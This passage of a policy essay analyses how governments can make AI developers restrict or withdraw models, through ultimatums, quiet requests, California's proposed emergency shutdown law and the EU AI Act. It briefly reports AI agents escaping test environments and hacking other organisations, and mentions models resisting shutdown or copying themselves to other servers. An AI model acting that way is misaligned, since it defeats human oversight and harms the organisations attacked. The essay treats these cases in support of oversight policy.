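Players in Robot Insurgency hoped to switch off infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but doubted that the government could manage it. They would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of which were abroad. The US government had more success in June 2026, when it sent one letter and got two models taken offline in an evening. That task was easier because a single company controlled access to both models.

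The European exercises came closest to a deadline demand on a developer. Officials considered restricting access to the model, but their government had publicly backed and funded the company, so acting against it would have meant admitting their own failure and harming a national asset. They lost their leverage when a rival model was released for download. An ultimatum to the first developer might have worked the day before that release and been pointless the day after, because no company can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

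These exercises show little about how the target of an ultimatum would respond, because almost all the players were on the same side. In the RAND scenarios, players argued with colleagues about what the government should do, and nobody had to decide whether to obey the government. Many players were not officials either. In Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

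### An experiment that would test a choice of options

None of these simulations tested an ultimatum whose target could choose to disable, transfer or hand over a model. Payne's players had deadlines and a long list of actions, but could not offer an opponent several ways to comply by a certain time.

A suitable experiment could put two teams in separate rooms, one playing a government and the other an AI developer. Researchers would randomly vary three features of the demand:

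- It has a 90-minute deadline or none.
- It allows one way to comply, disabling the model, or all three.
- It comes with a written promise that compliance will end the matter, or with no promise.

This gives eight combinations. The rest of the briefing would be the same in all of them, which would avoid the main weakness of Payne's comparison. Games without a deadline would end at a random moment, so no team could plan a gamble for the last turn. In half the games, the developer would secretly have a second copy of the model. The researchers would record whether the developer complied, whether it kept the copy and whether the government carried out its threat.

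RAND's two-hour format is long enough to play a 90-minute deadline in real time. Teams should be able to write their own moves, since a real developer might offer something not on the government's list. The scoring should also let both sides do well from a compromise, because if it rewards the more aggressive side, the results will mostly reflect the scoring rules.

Researchers would need about 95 games with each version of a feature to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% compliance by the usual statistical standard. Every game counts towards all three comparisons, so 192 games would be enough, 24 for each combination. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus involved 119 participants. At about 12 people a game, the experiment would need roughly 2,300 participants, or 1,152 with teams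 of three.

The earlier example of a two-week custody arrangement suggests that a choice of options helps only when there is time to use it. To test this and detect an effect of the same size, researchers would need about four times as many games, or 768. They could run the games with several AI models first, then repeat the most informative combinations with people.

Executives and former officials would be better players than students, but none of them would risk losing a real company. The experiment could therefore give a fair idea of which kind of ultimatum works better, but a much less reliable estimate of how often any ultimatum would succeed.

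## Do quiet requests and legal orders work better than ultimatums?

A government that wants a developer to hold back a model can ask quietly or use a law written for the purpose. The US government tried quiet requests in 2026. California has proposed a shutdown law, and the European Union already has a law that lets regulators take a model off the market.

### The request to pause cryptography research

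Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* for Axios, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to crack encryption itself.

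The request stayed secret until December 3, when the *New York Times* reported it. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), which summarises that report, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up work to small teams in close contact with the agency. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to do such research only through teams of that kind. A company that continued with a small supervised team would have ignored a request to stop but complied with a request to work only that way.

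None of these accounts mentions a deadline or a threat, so the request was closest to the try-and-see approach on George's scale. But the same government had used an export control order to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, so a developer could have wondered what might follow a refusal even without an explicit threat.

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, but that it is "unclear if all did". Reuters covered a White House meeting with AI companies on December 3, in a story carried by CNA. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal controls, but Reuters does not list a research pause among their commitments. The White House said that the recent discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

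OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement of December 5 announced no pause either. They said they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP inferred from this, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), that the companies were apparently still running encryption tests.

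AFP is probably right about the tests. But a company can test what a model is able to do without looking for new attacks, and restricting the findings to a few people is close to part of what the NSA wanted, so the companies may have partly complied. Outsiders can't check, because a paused research programme looks much the same to them as an active one, whereas in June anyone could see within minutes that Fable 5 was gone.

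### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

OpenAI's response to an earlier request is much better documented. On June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

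OpenAI agreed. Altman said this was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Complying was also fairly easy. Nobody was using GPT-5.6 yet, so no hospital or software company lost a tool it depended on, and OpenAI could present the limited preview as an ordinary step in a launch. Anthropic had chosen a similar restricted release for its first Mythos model in April.

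This is weak evidence that a polite request is enough, because Altman spoke 12 days after the order against Anthropic and had seen what the government could do to a company that did not cooperate. In the earlier inequality, the order raised OpenAI's estimate of the chance of punishment, even though the government had not threatened OpenAI.

A request may get less far when the government making it has little power. In May 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, so it could do little except talk to developers. OpenAI volunteered to give it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but had not gained access. A Commission spokesman avoided saying whether it had asked for access, so Anthropic may not have refused.

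### California's proposed shutdown order

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made the largest developers build a "kill switch" for their models. He returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. One of the resulting proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

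UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out how an order would work:

- **Trigger.** Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
- **Effect.** The order would apply at once, before any court had reviewed it.
- **Review.** The developer could challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily.
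- **Extent.** Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- **End.** They would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

The developer would get the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where the company cannot contain it.

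Before an emergency, developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access. Independent specialists would regularly test these plans and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. In June, Anthropic had no reliable way to block only foreign users, so it blocked everyone. A plan tested in advance might have allowed a narrower block.

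The trigger is hard to meet. An existing state law on AI safety defines a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths, more than $1 billion in theft or damage, or an incident involving chemical or biological weapons. If legislators keep that definition, the June jailbreak would almost certainly not have qualified on the evidence now public, since other models could find the same flaws. Officials worried about what someone might do with a better jailbreak would have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Critics could reasonably say that it may be too late by the time such evidence exists.

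Under the proposal, much of this evidence would come from licensed auditors, who would test models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted results. Auditors may hesitate to deliver bad news to the companies they depend on. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

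California cannot order any of this until the recommendations become law, and lawmakers could propose new bills from December 7. A shutdown order would also face the same technical limits as any other demand. Al Bayan reports that the panel called a full shutdown a last resort and acknowledged that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable.

### The European power to withdraw a model

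*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. "Request" understates the Commission's power, because the Act backs it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must consider the measure "necessary and appropriate". Before requiring safeguards against a risk, it must also have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger to the EU. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, even though withdrawal is the heavier measure. A company told to withdraw a model would probably argue that doing so requires at least as much evidence.

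The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission takes any measure. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The law therefore comes close to assuring the provider that accepted commitments will end the matter. Anthropic made several commitments to the US government in June, but no statute provided a way for them to formally end the dispute.

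Providers also have a right to be heard. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives them the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before authorities impose a measure. In urgent cases, authorities can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

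The European Commission has not used its power to restrict or withdraw an AI model. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's AI agent escapes. It received their replies on November 24 and has imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

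It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but would if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even after a successful withdrawal from the European market, the developer would keep the weights and could sell the model elsewhere.

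### Comparing the three instruments

| | Ultimatum | Quiet request | Order under a law for AI emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Minutes to days, if the target complies | Depends on the target's goodwill | Immediate under California's proposal; normally at least weeks in the EU |
| Evidence required | None | None | Set by law, and strictest in California's proposal |
| Room to contest | The target can refuse and risk the penalty | The target can refuse or bargain, but has nothing to appeal | A court can suspend or cancel the order |
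| Secrecy | Hard to keep if a product disappears | Possible for months | Limited, though officials can withhold some evidence |
| Risk of arbitrary use | High | High, and outsiders may never notice | Lower, if courts act promptly |

The laws in the last column have their own tests and safeguards, but not every legal order does. The June export control letter was a legal order, yet it took effect at once, without public consultation, under rules written for other purposes. Using the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon threatened to do, would also have stretched an old law to cover a new dispute. A developer facing orders like these is little better off than one facing an ultimatum, except that it can eventually go to court.

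Hasty orders can also hurt the government that issues them. After the June order, the NSA's red teams, which look for weaknesses by simulating attacks, lost access to Mythos. Defense One (2026) relayed an official's account that their permission had come through Project Glasswing. A requirement to consult other agencies might have revealed this problem before the letter went out.

A demand is easier to answer if the government must give its reasons. A company that knows the reason can offer a remedy the government had not thought of, or show that the concern is mistaken. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of any formal request to a company for information, what it wants and by when. By Anthropic's account, the June ultimatum came with no such details.

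Legal procedure can also make the assurance more believable. In the earlier invented example, a developer expected to lose 70 whether it disabled its model or refused, and it put the chance of a broken assurance at 20%. If a judge could force officials to lift an order once the danger had passed, the developer might lower that figure to 5%. Its expected loss from disabling the model would then fall from 70 to 62.5, with no change in the threat. This works only if the judge is willing to overrule officials who claim that national security is at stake. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's designation suggests that some judges would be reluctant.

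### Is legal procedure too slow?

OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped, and the Commission received the company's answers in late November. That may be fast enough to find out whether a company assessed its risks properly, but it would be far too slow to stop a model that was helping someone attack a power grid.

California's approach is to shut the model down first and hear the company afterwards. A calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $5 million a day, while a real danger costs an average of $95 million for each day the model stays up. Suppose also that a hearing takes 14 days and always establishes whether the danger is real, and that officials think there is a 20% chance that it is.

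| Order of events | Average loss during the hearing |
| --- | --- |
| Hearing first | 0.2 × 95 × 14 = $266 million |
| Shutdown first | 0.8 × 5 × 14 = $56 million |

With these figures, the shutdown should come before the hearing whenever the chance of a real danger is above 5%. The hearing's length doesn't affect that threshold, but a two-day hearing would cut both losses by six-sevenths. A government that wants emergency powers should therefore also want judges who can hear a case within days.

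The calculation is easy to abuse. An official who put the cost of a danger, if real, at $995 million a day could justify a shutdown on a 0.5% chance that it was real. Officials could argue for almost any figure when a danger is frightening and unfamiliar. This is a good reason to require evidence that the danger is real and imminent, so that officials can't compensate for weak evidence by imagining a worse disaster.

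An emergency order also comes too late if officials are slow to learn of the danger. Under the California recommendations, companies would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk and 48 hours to report other critical incidents, instead of the present 15 days. If a model copied itself to outside servers in the first hour, an order on the second day would be too late to contain it. A phone call to the developer would be no more effective by then, so the delay is a reason for earlier reporting more than for ultimatums.

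### What secrecy gains and costs

A quiet request spares the target the humiliation that Schelling thought made compellence difficult. If Anthropic or OpenAI did pause some cryptography research, its executives did not have to explain a retreat to investors, and officials did not have to defend a public threat. They could also change their minds without either side appearing to lose.

Secrecy also had a security benefit in this case. If it had been announced that AI had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, attackers would have known where to look before organisations could move to new methods. VandeHei calls the arrangement a secret regulatory regime "in some ways" but concludes that it looks like "smart, proactive thinking".

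But organisations can't prepare for a danger they don't know about. VandeHei reports that the secret held for months. On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, which the newly found weaknesses do not affect. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. A bank that learned of the problem in December could have begun the same work months earlier if it had known. An earlier warning would also have alerted attackers, so it is hard to say whether officials chose the right moment.

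The agency making the request may have interests of its own. In 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA had pushed a random number generator into a federal encryption standard with a flaw that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said could only be described as a back door. Two years later, Representative Thomas Massie won a House vote, 383 to 43, to stop the federal standards body from working with the NSA to alter such standards, but the final bill left the measure out. Massie now predicts that AI will find the agency's secret back doors, if it hasn't already. If he is right, the NSA might want a pause to protect its own methods of spying.

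There is no public evidence that this was the motive. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the weaknesses they found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which does not sound like a planted flaw. But the request and the findings are secret, so outsiders cannot check what the NSA and the companies say. A court or a congressional committee could review the agency's reasons confidentially, without publishing the weaknesses.

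Secrecy also wastes a chance to build trust. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models but does not say whether it used requests or threats. Officials may have been careful and lifted each restriction as soon as they could, but other developers cannot learn from that record if they never hear of it. In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, a known history of restraint made a challenger's assurances more believable.

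### Why would a developer want the government to have this power?

When Anthropic objected to the June order, it asked for a transparent statutory process, not an end to government power over AI models. In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in AI development, which several other industry leaders endorsed. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

Asked on December 2 whether AI could kill everyone, Massie replied that some chief executives want people to believe this so that the public can't run the technology at home. "They want to keep it on their servers," he said, and he accused companies and the government of trying to keep power among a few people.

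A shutdown law could favour companies that keep their weights private. Anthropic can withdraw a model in an evening, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall them, so a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models might make it illegal to publish the weights of powerful ones. Large companies would also find it easier than small ones to afford auditors and tested containment plans. And any developer would prefer a process with hearings to another 90-minute phone call.

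Several of the largest developers fought hard against the 2024 California bill, which included a kill switch and outside audits. Their opposition is some evidence against the accusation that such rules are simply a gift to big companies. It isn't conclusive, because they may have objected to other parts of the bill, such as clearer legal liability for harm, and a company can oppose one version of a law while hoping to shape the next.

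A developer's motives are also weak evidence of whether its proposal is sound. Anthropic had an obvious interest in complaining about the June order, but it was right that nobody had given it a standard to meet. Legislators could address the risk of favouritism more directly by applying the toughest duties only to the most capable models and helping smaller developers pay for audits. For models with downloadable weights, they would have to require the tests before release.
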